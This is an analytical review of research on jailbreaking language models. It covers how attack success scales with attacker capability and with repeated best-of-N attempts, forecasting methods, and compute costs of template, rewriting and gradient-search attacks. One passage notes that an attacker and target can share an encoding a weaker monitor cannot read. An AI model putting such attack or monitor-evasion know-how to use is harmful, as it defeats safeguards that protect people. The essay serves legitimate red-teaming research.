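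In CAISI's hijacking test, newly developed attacks raised success against the same model from 11% to 81%, a much bigger jump. On the logit scale, this equals the gain from replacing an attacker at 0.62 with one at about 0.93. The comparison is rough because CAISI's attackers were people and their task was prompt injection. Still, it gives a tester with a fixed budget some reason to adapt the attack to the target before paying for a more capable attacking model.

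### The forecast for human red teamers

Panfilov and colleagues conclude from the curve that human attacks should eventually stop working. Models gain capability from year to year while people don't, so if a human red teamer is treated as an attacker with fixed capability, the gap between attacker and target turns negative and keeps widening.

To see how fast this could happen, assume for illustration that a human expert counts as an attacker with a score of 0.90. The formula predicts that the expert would succeed on 65% of requests against a target at 0.80, 31% against one at 0.90, 11% against one at 0.95 and 2% against one at 0.98. The expert's success rate would fall from 65% to 2% within a few generations of models.

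Every step of this needs an assumption, and one of the shakier ones is that a person's multiple-choice score predicts how well they attack models. For language models the two go together, perhaps because training improves many abilities at once. People's abilities are more uneven, so someone good at persuading models might do badly on the chemistry and law questions, or the reverse. In results that Schwinn and colleagues cited in early 2025, human jailbreakers still beat the automated attacks, which suggests that people had skills the benchmark didn't measure.

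The forecast also assumes that the line fitted to models applies to people, including people who make far more than 25 attempts. It further assumes that these people work without AI, so their capability stays fixed. Real red teamers use AI models to draft and vary their attacks, so their effective capability rises as the models available to them improve.

Finally, it holds the methods constant. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on two years of jailbreak testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that the institute's attackers came up with more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. In the formula, b has been rising while the gap shrinks, and which change has the larger effect is an empirical question.

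By December 2025, the forecast had not come true for experts with ample time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that month, states that the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined. Finding one was taking more effort on some systems, as the forecast implied, but the institute gives a different reason for the increase.

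### The case for safety investment

Davies thinks most of the improvement in robustness so far has come from targeted spending by companies on things like extra safety training and separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations. Davies recalled that people used to expect robustness to improve automatically as models became more capable, because a smarter model would understand the situation well enough that nobody could talk it into giving harmful help.

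The statistical evidence comes from a contest the institute ran with Gray Swan in March and April 2025, before the one CAISI described. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, which acted as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. Contestants tried to make each agent break its stated rules, such as by getting it to leak another patient's medical records. They could talk to the agent directly or plant instructions in data it read. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

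*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, compares each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. More capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better, but the UK AI Security Institute puts the R² of this relationship at 0.097, so a straight line through the points accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness between models.

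Comparisons between individual models also show that capability does not reliably predict robustness. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had comparable capability, but attacks succeeded against them at substantially different rates. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability benchmarks, but it was not proportionally more robust. One reusable attack template succeeded against Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in 45% of scenarios and against Cohere's Command-R, a much less capable model, in 33%. Letting models reason for longer made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust and had almost no effect on o3-mini.

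The UK AI Security Institute adds that the target's capability can even help the attacker. If the target understands a language or an encoding that the weaker model monitoring it doesn't, the attacker and the target can communicate in it without the monitor understanding. A more capable target then needs a better monitor just to remain as robust as before.

An R² of 0.097 does not show that investment explains the rest. Nobody entered safety spending into the calculation, and the remaining nine-tenths of the variation also contains noise and accidents of which attacks happened to be in the sample. The better evidence for investment comes from comparisons within one model. Davies reported that the same model took the institute's experts about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. General capability can't explain that difference, since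 the model is equally capable in both cases. Its developer had put much more work into defending the first category. (Biology may also be easier to defend, because a filter for dangerous requests there blocks fewer legitimate ones.)

### Whether the two findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once one notices that Panfilov and colleagues varied the attacker and the contest analysis didn't.

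For any single target, the target's score is constant, so the formula becomes logit(ASR) = k × logit(attacker's score) + a constant specific to that target. A good fit shows that attackers with higher scores succeed more often against that target. It cannot show that the target's own capability protects it, because that capability doesn't vary. Showing that requires comparing targets and finding that the intercept b stays about the same from weak targets to strong ones, which it didn't for the early Llama models.

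The contest data bear only on the comparison between targets. They cast doubt on the claim that a more capable target will be harder to break. The human forecast depends on that claim because it keeps the attacker fixed and lets the target improve. The data don't contradict the finding that capable models make better attackers, and a tester can still use the formula to choose between attackers for a given target.

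Even there, the contest is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers took attacks that people had invented against one model, replayed them on others, and used the average success rate as their measure of robustness. A replayed attack can't adapt, so a model might resist it because the model is clever, or only because its weak spots lie elsewhere, where an attacker who could adapt would find them. In the 600 pairs, attackers worked on each target model directly. The goals also differed, since the HarmBench attacks aimed to elicit plainly harmful content, whereas an attack on many of the contest's agents only had to make the agent do something its instructions ruled out.

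The contest also had only 20 target models. An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.66, which would be fairly strong. The targets were all leading companies' models from roughly the same period, whereas Panfilov and colleagues used models of widely different sizes and abilities. A trend that is clear across a wide range can disappear within a narrow one, just as height predicts basketball skill less well among professional players than in the general population.

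Earlier research doesn't settle whether larger models are harder to attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* notes that larger image classifiers tend to be more robust, while game-playing systems with superhuman skill have remained easy to exploit. It also cites a 2022 study in which Ganguli and colleagues had people attack language models of three sizes. Models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they grew. The other three types showed no such trend: plain language models, models that only had a prompt asking them to be helpful and harmless, and models that drafted several answers and gave the least harmful ones. This last type was the hardest of the four to attack.

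Three sizes are too few to establish much, but the pattern would explain both sets of results. A more capable model is better at recognising what an attacker is trying to do, but this helps only if training has also taught it to refuse. A separate classifier can stop an attack whether or not the model recognises it. If this is right, capability makes a given amount of safety training more effective but does little without it. A direct test would give a range of models the same safety training and attack each one afresh with the same set of attackers.

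I think the institute makes the stronger argument about what made the best-defended systems of 2025 hard to break, and that the forecast for human red teamers is still a guess. For a tester, this makes a target's benchmark score a poor guide to how strong an attack it needs. Two models with identical scores may need quite different attackers. The contest paper suggests using how widely an attack transfers to other models as a rough measure of its strength, which avoids knowledge benchmarks altogether.

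## Repeated attempts and the forecast for larger budgets

The simplest way to strengthen an attack is to repeat it. A *best-of-N* attack sends the target up to N randomly altered versions of a request and stops at the first success. The tester can raise N without changing anything else, which makes it easy to see how the success rate depends on the budget of attempts. A practical question is whether a tester limited to 100 attempts per request can predict what an attacker would achieve with 10,000.

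### Best-of-N in 2024

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) ran the attack on the leading models of the time. They took 159 requests from HarmBench and made small random changes to the text of each, up to 10,000 times. For models that accept pictures or speech, they varied how the written request looked or how the spoken one sounded, up to 7,200 times. A language model judged the responses, and the researchers checked by hand everything it flagged.

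Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once, unaltered. With 100 altered versions of each request, the success rate was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. GPT-4o reached 89%, and all eight text models reached at least 50%. A run with 100 versions per request cost $9 on GPT-4o and drew harmful help on half of the requests.

Much of this success was luck, since an altered request that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time. The alterations helped because they added variety. Over 500 attempts on three text models, altered requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as unaltered ones.

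Fixed disguises have since become much less effective. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports roughly 50,000 attempts on each model with a tool that disguises requests in preset ways. Of these, 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Fable 5 (0.04%). Persuasive rewording succeeded more often, at 3.00% and 0.42% respectively.

Those are percentages of attempts, while the 2024 figures are percentages of requests, and the difference greatly affects a forecast. If every request had a 0.04% chance of breaking on each attempt, 10,000 attempts would break 98% of them, but more attempts would break few others if all 17 successes came from a handful of weak requests.

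### Why the success rate grows slowly

Nguyen and colleagues warn that putting an average chance into the formula for repeated attempts generally gives the wrong answer. For example, two models might each fail on 1% of attempts. On the first, every request has a 1% chance of succeeding, so 100 attempts per request break 63% of requests. On the second, a tenth of the requests have a 10% chance and the rest can't be broken, so 100 attempts per request break 10% of requests and further attempts break no more.

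Real requests range from very easy to very hard to break. If each attempt has chance p of breaking a request, the request remains unbroken after N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. This probability is near 1 if p is far below 1/N and near 0 if p is far above it. The requests still unbroken after N attempts are therefore roughly those with p below 1/N.

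The next step is to count them. Suppose that near zero the density of requests with chance p is C × p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. If b is 1, the density is flat. If b is less than 1, it rises steeply towards zero, which means that a lot of requests are very hard. The share with p below 1/N is the area under this curve from 0 to 1/N:

share below 1/N = (C / b) × N^(−b)

The exact calculation replaces the sharp cut-off at 1/N with the smooth factor e^(−pN). That changes only the constant:

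share unbroken ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which gives a fixed number once b is known. Each request's chance of survival falls exponentially with N, but the share of all requests that survive falls only as a power of N, because the hardest requests make up more and more of those left.

When b = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share of unbroken requests by 10^(−0.3), or about a half. If half the requests are unbroken after 100 attempts, about a quarter are unbroken after 1,000 and about 13% after 10,000. If all the requests were equally hard to break and half were unbroken after 100 attempts, only about one in a million would be unbroken after 2,000.

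Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked this out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* to explain a puzzle in the best-of-N results. Hughes and colleagues had found that −log(ASR) = a × N^(−b) fitted their data well. (When the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost the same as the unbroken share, so the two formulas agree.) Yet by simple probability, the chance that a given request stays unbroken should fall exponentially with repeated attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this exponential fall for individual requests and proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears overall only if the density near zero has the form p^(b−1).

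Their explanation also covers the exception, Llama 3 8B, where success had risen faster than any power law. Attacks on that model succeeded on every request within the budget, so there was no long tail of very hard requests to slow the curve.

### Forecasting from a small test

If the exponent b stays constant, a tester can estimate it from a small test and skip the large one. Hughes and colleagues fitted their formula to the first 1,000 attempts and extended it to the full budget. The forecasts missed the observed success rate by 4.6 percentage points on average and were consistently too low for models that ended up with high success rates.

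*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) identifies several faults in fitting a line to the success curve. The success rates at 10, 50 and 100 attempts all come from the same responses, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may also appear only after the easy requests have succeeded, in which case a small test measures the wrong part of the curve. Some of the fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%.

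Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how difficulty varies between requests and calculate the curve from that. They fit a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, to the number of successes on each request. They also make more attempts on the hardest requests. Whether an easy request succeeds on 25% or 75% of attempts barely affects a forecast at 10,000 attempts, since it will succeed at least once either way.

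Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They fit a Beta distribution to get the power law's exponent, then used the power law to shrink the unbroken share they had measured, as in the example with b = 0.3. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the repeated-attempts formula gave an error of 12.04 points.

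They also ran the calculation backwards to estimate how many attempts would break 95% of requests. Using 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466 for one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, and the true number was 484. For another attack on the same model, they predicted about 380, and the true number was 320.

The ranking of two attacks also changed with the budget. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random text changes did worse than a trained attack at one attempt per request but better by 15 attempts.

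### The worst query among many

A developer whose service answers millions of queries may care more about whether any of them will produce a dangerous answer than about what share of them do. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this from a few hundred queries.

They start by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, its chance of producing the unwanted behaviour on one try. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses has some chance of succeeding, so a test with no failures is still informative. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and keep only the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the top score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit that line and extend it to forecast the top score for larger numbers of queries.

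Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from six to four. If each further tenfold increase in queries lowers the exponent by a third of its current value, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time.

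Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but is narrower than what an attacker wants. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a key term. In that test, the forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were right three times out of four.

The forecasts can also help testers choose an attacker. When the choice was between a cheap model and an expensive one to write the queries, choosing by forecast gave the better use of a fixed budget 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. The forecast-based choice was right 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

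The forecast assumes that later queries come from the same source as earlier ones. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt, or forecasts for more than a thousand times as many queries as the test used. A fit to ten queries can also change a lot if one of them is unusual.

### Ten thousand attempts and no fixed exponent

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law itself. The argument uses a *trap model*, borrowed from the physics of glass, in which a particle sits in a trap until a random kick takes it over the edge. In this case the trap is the model's refusal. Each request has a base barrier α, and each altered version of it adds a random extra barrier η, usually small and occasionally large. The chance that one response is harmful is

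p = e^(−α − η/T)

where T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is. When Biroli varied the temperature, the base barrier stayed the same and the extra ones changed in proportion to 1/T, as the formula requires.

Five numbers then describe a model's safety under a given attack: the average base barrier, how much it varies between requests, how easily alterations get past the refusal, how much that varies, and the correlation between the two kinds of barrier. For an attacker who takes one response per version, the average and spread of the *effective barrier* are enough. A request's effective barrier is minus the natural logarithm of its average chance of success per attempt. An effective barrier of 3 corresponds to a chance of about 5%, and one of 4.6 to about 1%.

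Biroli measured these for five open models by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, a white-box attack.

| Model | Noise | Average barrier | Typical chance per attempt | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.038 | 0.72 | 49% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.038 | 4.40 | 1.2% | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.048 | 3.07 | 4.6% | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.080 | 3.03 | 4.8% | 0.69 |
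| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.015 | 2.75 | 6.4% | 1.89 |

Both models in the first two rows faced the same noise, so comparing them shows how much the instruction and safety training achieved. The table isn't a basis for ranking the model families, however. The same amount of noise does more damage in some families than in others, so Biroli tuned it for each, aiming for a typical success rate of 1% to 5%. This keeps success rates away from 0% and 100%, but it also removes much of the difference in robustness that a ranking would measure. Doubling the noise on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 0.024 to 0.048 lowered its average barrier from 6.8 to 3.1.

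The spread in an attack's chance of success across requests matters as much as the average. Suppose two models both have a typical chance of 1% per attempt, with a spread of 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second. With 10 attempts per request, the attack succeeds on about 11% of requests to the first model and 23% to the second, which has more easy requests. With 1,000 attempts, it succeeds on 99.8% for the first and 89% for the second, which also has more very hard requests. The first model would therefore look safer to a tester who makes 10 attempts per request and weaker to one who makes 1,000.

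In the trap model, effective barriers follow a bell curve across requests, so extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law requires, and the exponent b keeps rising as the budget grows. The mathematics of Schaeffer and colleagues still holds, but Biroli disputes their assumption about how many requests have a per-attempt success rate very close to zero. That assumption is hard to check with 159 requests and 10,000 attempts at each.

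Biroli tested this with 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on the two smaller Qwen instruct models. On the 7B model, the exponent was 0.33 at 30 attempts, 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. Some rise would occur even under a true power law until the easy requests had been broken, but the measured rise showed no sign of levelling off. With these exponents, the share of requests still unbroken falls about tenfold between 100 and 3,000 attempts, whereas an exponent fixed at 0.49 would give a fivefold fall.

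A forecast that holds the exponent fixed therefore tends to make a model look safer than it is. This fits the earlier results, in which Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the weaker models and nine of Feng and colleagues' twelve forecasts for 1,000 attempts were also too low, though mostly by very little.

Beyond 100 altered versions, Biroli's predictions of the unbroken share were off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models, while the Beta method of Feng and colleagues was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. However, Biroli's fit saved no computation, because it used 300 responses to each of the 100 versions, or 30,000 per request, to predict the result of 10,000 attempts. The fit is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but the models were small, and Biroli tried ordinary text changes on only one of them.

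Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that prompt injection can turn slow polynomial growth in success into exponential growth, which is a different departure from the power law. Biroli suggests that a switch to exponential behaviour may only reflect a short list of requests. Once attacks have succeeded on all but the hardest request, the curve describes only that request, and the chance that any single request remains unbroken falls exponentially with repeated attempts. In Biroli's data the switch came later when the list was longer, as this explanation predicts. Biroli did not repeat the injection experiment, so the explanation may not apply to it.

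### Requests that never broke

Every forecast depends on the hardest requests, which a small test measures least accurately. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be 2% or one in a billion.

Leaving out such requests, because nobody can estimate a rate from no successes, can make a model look less robust than it is. An earlier version of Biroli's analysis fitted each request separately and dropped those with fewer than three successes or with implausible fits. For Llama this removed 20 of the 100 requests, including many of those the model resisted best, and the average barrier came out at 2.05 instead of 2.75. The typical chance of success per attempt therefore appeared to be 13% when it was closer to 6%.

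Treating a request as unbreakable because no attempt has broken it yet causes the opposite error, a forecast that is too low. The simple method that Feng and colleagues used for comparison made this assumption and predicted a success rate of 77% for an attack that reached 93%.

The better approach comes from medical statistics. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, statisticians know only that the survival time is longer than the study, and they call the observation *censored*. Similarly, a request that fails in all 100 attempts stays in the calculation, with a chance of success per attempt that is probably below 3%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under a stricter judge, keeping these requests reduced the typical error in forecasting the share of unbroken requests from a factor of 1.5 to 1.07.

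### When a small test is enough

Extending a best-of-N result about tenfold is reasonably safe if the small test has already broken a good part of the requests. Errors of two to five percentage points are small enough for many decisions. The requests, the judge and the way of altering the text must stay the same, and the attempts must differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that 100 of its attempts were in effect a single attempt repeated, because neither the prompt nor the model's output varied. It recommends counting the distinct responses, which takes one line of code.

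When a forecast extends to a budget a hundred times larger than the one tested, it starts to depend on the assumed shape of the curve. A tester can make the forecast twice, once with a Beta distribution and once with a bell curve of barriers. The larger test may be unnecessary if both forecasts lead to the same decision, but otherwise someone has to run it.

The larger test is also needed when the small one finds almost nothing. If all 100 attempts at each request fail, the success rate at 10,000 attempts could be close to zero or close to 100%, and fitting a different curve cannot determine which. The larger test is needed too when a single failure would be serious, because the result then depends on a few extreme cases.

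Such a test can use far fewer attempts than its maximum, since testing on a request can stop once an attempt succeeds. In the example with b = 0.3, a test of up to 10,000 attempts per request would use about 1,800 on average. This requires a reliable judge, because false alarms accumulate over many attempts and would end some searches too early.

None of these forecasts covers an attacker who learns from failed attempts. When attempts are independent, the easy scenarios break first, so the rate at which the rest break can only fall. Kurakin and colleagues saw the rate rise when their note-sharing agents attacked Gemini 4 Argon. The first 150 attempts broke 13% of scenarios, and the next 170 broke 24% of the remainder. With only 100 scenarios, chance may explain part of the rise, but a forecast made at 150 attempts would have been far too optimistic about the model's robustness.

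## The computing cost of an attack, and what cheap attacks can predict

Measuring an attack by its number of attempts assumes that every attempt takes the same amount of computation. That works for best-of-N, where the attempts are all alike, but it can mislead when a tester compares different kinds of attack. One attempt may only require pasting a request into a ready-made template, while another may need more than a hundred passes through the target model to produce a prompt. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore measured attacks by the computation they used. The idea comes from cryptography, where the *work factor* of a cipher is the effort it takes to break it. They ran three attacks on open models with at most 8 billion parameters.

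### What one attempt costs

The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single addition or multiplication. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes about two operations per parameter. A forward pass, in which the model reads or writes text, therefore costs about

C ≈ 2 × N × L

operations, where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. When a model with 7 billion parameters writes an answer of 250 tokens, it uses 2 × 7 billion × 250 = 3.5 trillion operations, or 3.5 TFLOPs. A backward pass, which produces the gradients, costs about twice as much as a forward pass over the same text.

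The template attack disguises the request with one of eight ready-made templates, chosen at random. The only computation is the target's answer, so an attempt on the 7-billion-parameter model takes 3.5 TFLOPs. The rewriting attack, PAIR, adds one pass through the model that rewords the request.

The gradient search attack is GCG, which appends a string to the request and revises it in steps. Each step runs one backward pass to find promising changes to the string, tests 128 of them with one forward pass each, keeps the best and has the target generate an answer. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the backward pass as three forward passes to allow for overheads, which makes 131 passes per step. If the request and string together have 100 tokens and the target has 7 billion parameters, a step takes 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 = 183 TFLOPs, plus 3.5 for the answer. Ten gradient search attempts of one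 step each therefore use about 1,870 TFLOPs of the target's compute, compared with 35 for ten template attempts.

Every attempt also includes a pass through the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model. The paper's totals don't match its own formula. By that formula, one pass at the judge's average input of about 2,000 tokens would take 32 TFLOPs, yet the paper reports a total of 8.2 TFLOPs for breaking its smallest model with templates. The comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the absolute figures.

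### The risk-compute curve

The researchers attacked each of 200 HarmBench requests up to ten times, stopping at the first success. For each limit on attempts, they calculated the share of requests on which an attack had succeeded and the average computation used per request. Plotting that share against the computation gives a *risk-compute curve*.

Suppose each attempt takes 10 TFLOPs, and the first attempt succeeds on 30 of 100 requests. The curve's first point is at 10 TFLOPs and 30%. Only the other 70 requests need a second attempt, so it adds 7 TFLOPs to the average per request. If it succeeds on 20 more, the second point is at 17 TFLOPs and 50%.

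The *compute to 50% risk* is the average computation at which the attack has broken half the requests, here 17 TFLOPs. If the attack doesn't break half the requests within its budget, the paper records this value as infinite. A small difference in success rate near the threshold can therefore change the value from finite to infinite, as when an attack ends at 49% instead of 50%.

*Average efficiency* has no such threshold. It is based on the area under the curve, so an attack scores well if it breaks many requests early. The paper defines it as that area divided by the total computation, which would give the average height of the curve. But its figures are in risk per TFLOP, so the researchers must have divided by the computation a second time. Either way, a higher number means the attacker gets more for each unit of computation.

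### Model size and training stages

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Between the versions with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for gradient search, from 20 to 400 TFLOPs, but only 2.8-fold for templates, from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs. They conclude that size protects a model well against attacks that need a lot of compute but barely protects it against those that need little.

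Much of this contrast comes from how compute is counted. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each gradient step takes about 15 times as much compute even if the model is no harder to break. Resistance therefore accounts for only about a third more effort. The factor is smaller for templates partly because the judge uses the same amount of compute whatever the target's size, and with a target this small the judge uses most of the total.

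The attack success rates after ten attempts don't depend on how compute is counted, and they support a weaker version of the conclusion. As the model grew, the rate fell from 99% to 73% for gradient search and from 99% to 94% for templates.

A second comparison followed one model through its training. Tulu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published a copy after each stage. The base model only continues text. The later stages trained it first on example answers, then on preferences between pairs of answers, and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

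| Tulu 3 after | Templates: TFLOPs to 50% risk | Templates: ASR | Gradient search: TFLOPs to 50% risk | Gradient search: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base training | 9.2 | 100% | 59.3 | 100% |
| Example answers | 52.4 | 50% | never reached | 31% |
| Preferences | 40.9 | 67% | 521.2 | 52% |
| Checkable tasks | 25.7 | 90% | 503.6 | 54% |

The model was most robust after training on example answers. Each later stage made it less robust, except that the last made no clear difference against gradient search. The success rate of rewriting attacks fell from 100% to 42%, then rose to 75% and 79% after the later stages. The change is as clear from success rates alone as from the amount of computing the attacks needed. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks, and that rewarding correct answers did not reinforce refusals. They tested neither explanation. Whatever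 the cause, a developer who tests an early copy and releases a later one could miss the change.

### One model, with and without safety training

The most instructive comparison is between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with additional reinforcement learning for safety. All three attacks ran on both models, with the same requests and judge.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B: TFLOPs to 50% risk | SafeRL: TFLOPs to 50% risk | Qwen3-4B: ASR | SafeRL: ASR |
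|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 21.2 | 24.5 | 86% | 83% |
| Rewriting | 31.3 | 44.8 | 98% | 75% |
| Gradient search | never reached | 189.0 | 36% | 67% |

The choice of attack affects which of the two models looks safer. A tester who used only rewriting would report that safety training had cut the success rate by 23 percentage points, while one who used only templates would report almost no effect. With gradient search, the success rate nearly doubled after safety training, from about 72 of the 200 requests to about 134.

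The pattern is unlikely to be due to the choice of the 200 requests. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests that partly overlaps with HarmBench, the success rate of gradient search went from 28% to 63% and that of rewriting from 96% to 74%. Templates succeeded on 83% and 84% of requests, so the small benefit of safety training against templates doesn't show up in the success rate on that set.

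Even with a single attack, the models' ranking can depend on the computing budget. Under rewriting, the original model was more robust than SafeRL at small budgets but less robust at larger ones.

According to the paper, SafeRL was trained on attacks written in ordinary language, which never include the odd strings that gradient search produces. This would explain why the training gave no protection against gradient search, but not why it made the model less resistant to it. Something in the training must have weakened whatever resistance the original model had, and nobody has yet shown what.

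Which result matters depends on the threat model. Anyone can download Qwen3-4B and run gradient search on it. To attack a model behind an interface, an attacker would have to develop the string on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested strings developed on the smallest Qwen2.5 model against Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The strings succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The success rate soon levelled off, so more computation would not have helped much.

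Under a worst-case reading, much of the reversal goes away. If an attacker may pick the best of the three attacks, the original model fails on 98% of requests with rewriting, while SafeRL fails on 83% with templates. (An attacker who ran all three on SafeRL would break more than 83%, so the true gap could be small.)

The computation needed also varied by type of request. With templates, breaking SafeRL took about five times as much computation for harassment requests as for cybercrime. For cybercrime and other illegal activity, the attack was more efficient on SafeRL than on the original model. An average improvement from safety training therefore doesn't show improvement on the particular kind of harm a tester cares about.

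### An expensive attack is not necessarily a strong one

Gradient search used by far the most computation of the three attacks, but it had the lowest success rate on seven of the nine models tested with all three. Templates used the least computation and had the highest success rate on four of those seven. On the other two models, all three attacks succeeded on nearly every request. Using more computation within one method usually helps, but the difference in computation between methods is a poor guide to which is stronger.

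The researchers gave gradient search only ten steps of 128 candidates. Nasr and colleagues give its usual run as 500 steps of 512, which is 200 times as many candidates. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) tested both attacks at close to their usual settings on ten open models, and the order reversed, with gradient search averaging 28% and rewriting 13%. But a random search for a string, combined with a hand-written template, reached 89% with less computation than gradient search. The small budget therefore explains some of gradient search's weak result, but the general point still holds.

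Gradient search also uses computation inefficiently. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) calculated that one step of the search takes as much computation as sampling 92 answers. The usual practice is to optimise a prompt at length and then sample a single answer. When they shifted computation from optimising to sampling, success rates rose by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation, or the computation needed for the same result fell by a factor of up to 100. The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. With one answer per prompt, gradient search succeeded on 20% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 37% of those to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 answers, it succeeded on 87% and 79%, respectively.

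Testers who report how much compute an attack used should therefore say what the compute was used for. *AdversariaLLM (2025)*, a software toolbox for such tests, records the compute used to find a prompt separately from the compute used to sample answers to it.

### Cheap tests that rank models

If attacks that use more compute are not always stronger, one that uses little may be enough to tell which models are weak. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, looked for low-compute tests that predict the results of a high-compute one. Their high-compute test combined six attacks, including PAIR, GCG and a collection of human-written templates. They sent each harmful request to the target model in 727 versions and counted the combined attack as successful if any version worked. They ran this test on 33 small open models from families such as Llama,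 Mistral and Gemma, making more than 7 million attempts.

They tried three substitutes that need little compute. *Direct prompting* sends the harmful request unchanged and needs only black-box access. *Prefilling* writes the first words of the model's answer for it, which some commercial services have allowed. An *embedding-space attack* uses white-box access to alter the numbers that represent the text inside the model. It doesn't have to find real words that produce those numbers, which makes the search far easier. No outside user of a chatbot could carry out this attack, so it's useful only for measurement.

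The full set of attacks took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on one H100, a data-centre processor. Direct prompting and prefilling took one second, and the embedding-space attack took about five. For 300 requests per model, the full set would take six days, direct prompting and prefilling five minutes, and the embedding-space attack about 25 minutes.

Direct prompting produced the best ranking. Across model families, its rank correlation with the compute-intensive test was 0.94, where 1 would mean that both put the models in exactly the same order. The other two substitutes reached 0.79 and 0.90. Direct prompting succeeded on fewer than 5% of requests for all but the weakest models, but a model that fails on 4% of plain requests is usually easier to break with more effort than one that fails on 1%.

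A model with a direct success rate of 3% can have a very high rate under attack, so the direct rate can't be used to estimate how often a determined attacker would succeed. The embedding-space attack was better at predicting the rate itself and not just the order of the models, with a linear correlation of up to 0.87. A correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variation between models unexplained.

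Small failure rates also take more requests to detect. If a model fails on 2% of plain requests, a test of 50 finds no failure 36% of the time, while a test of 300 almost always finds one. Beyer and colleagues found that direct prompting ranked models best only with 50 requests or more, and they expect that number to grow as models improve. It has probably grown a lot already. In the 2024 best-of-N study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on only one of 159 plain requests. To rank several models with failure rates that low, a tester would need thousands of plain requests, and the method would save much less computing.

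The correlations also cover models ranging from those with hardly any safety training to those trained specifically against attacks, and such a varied group is easier to rank than a group of similarly robust models. Some of the 33 models were checkpoints from the safety training of a single Llama 3 model, so they are not 33 independent pieces of evidence.

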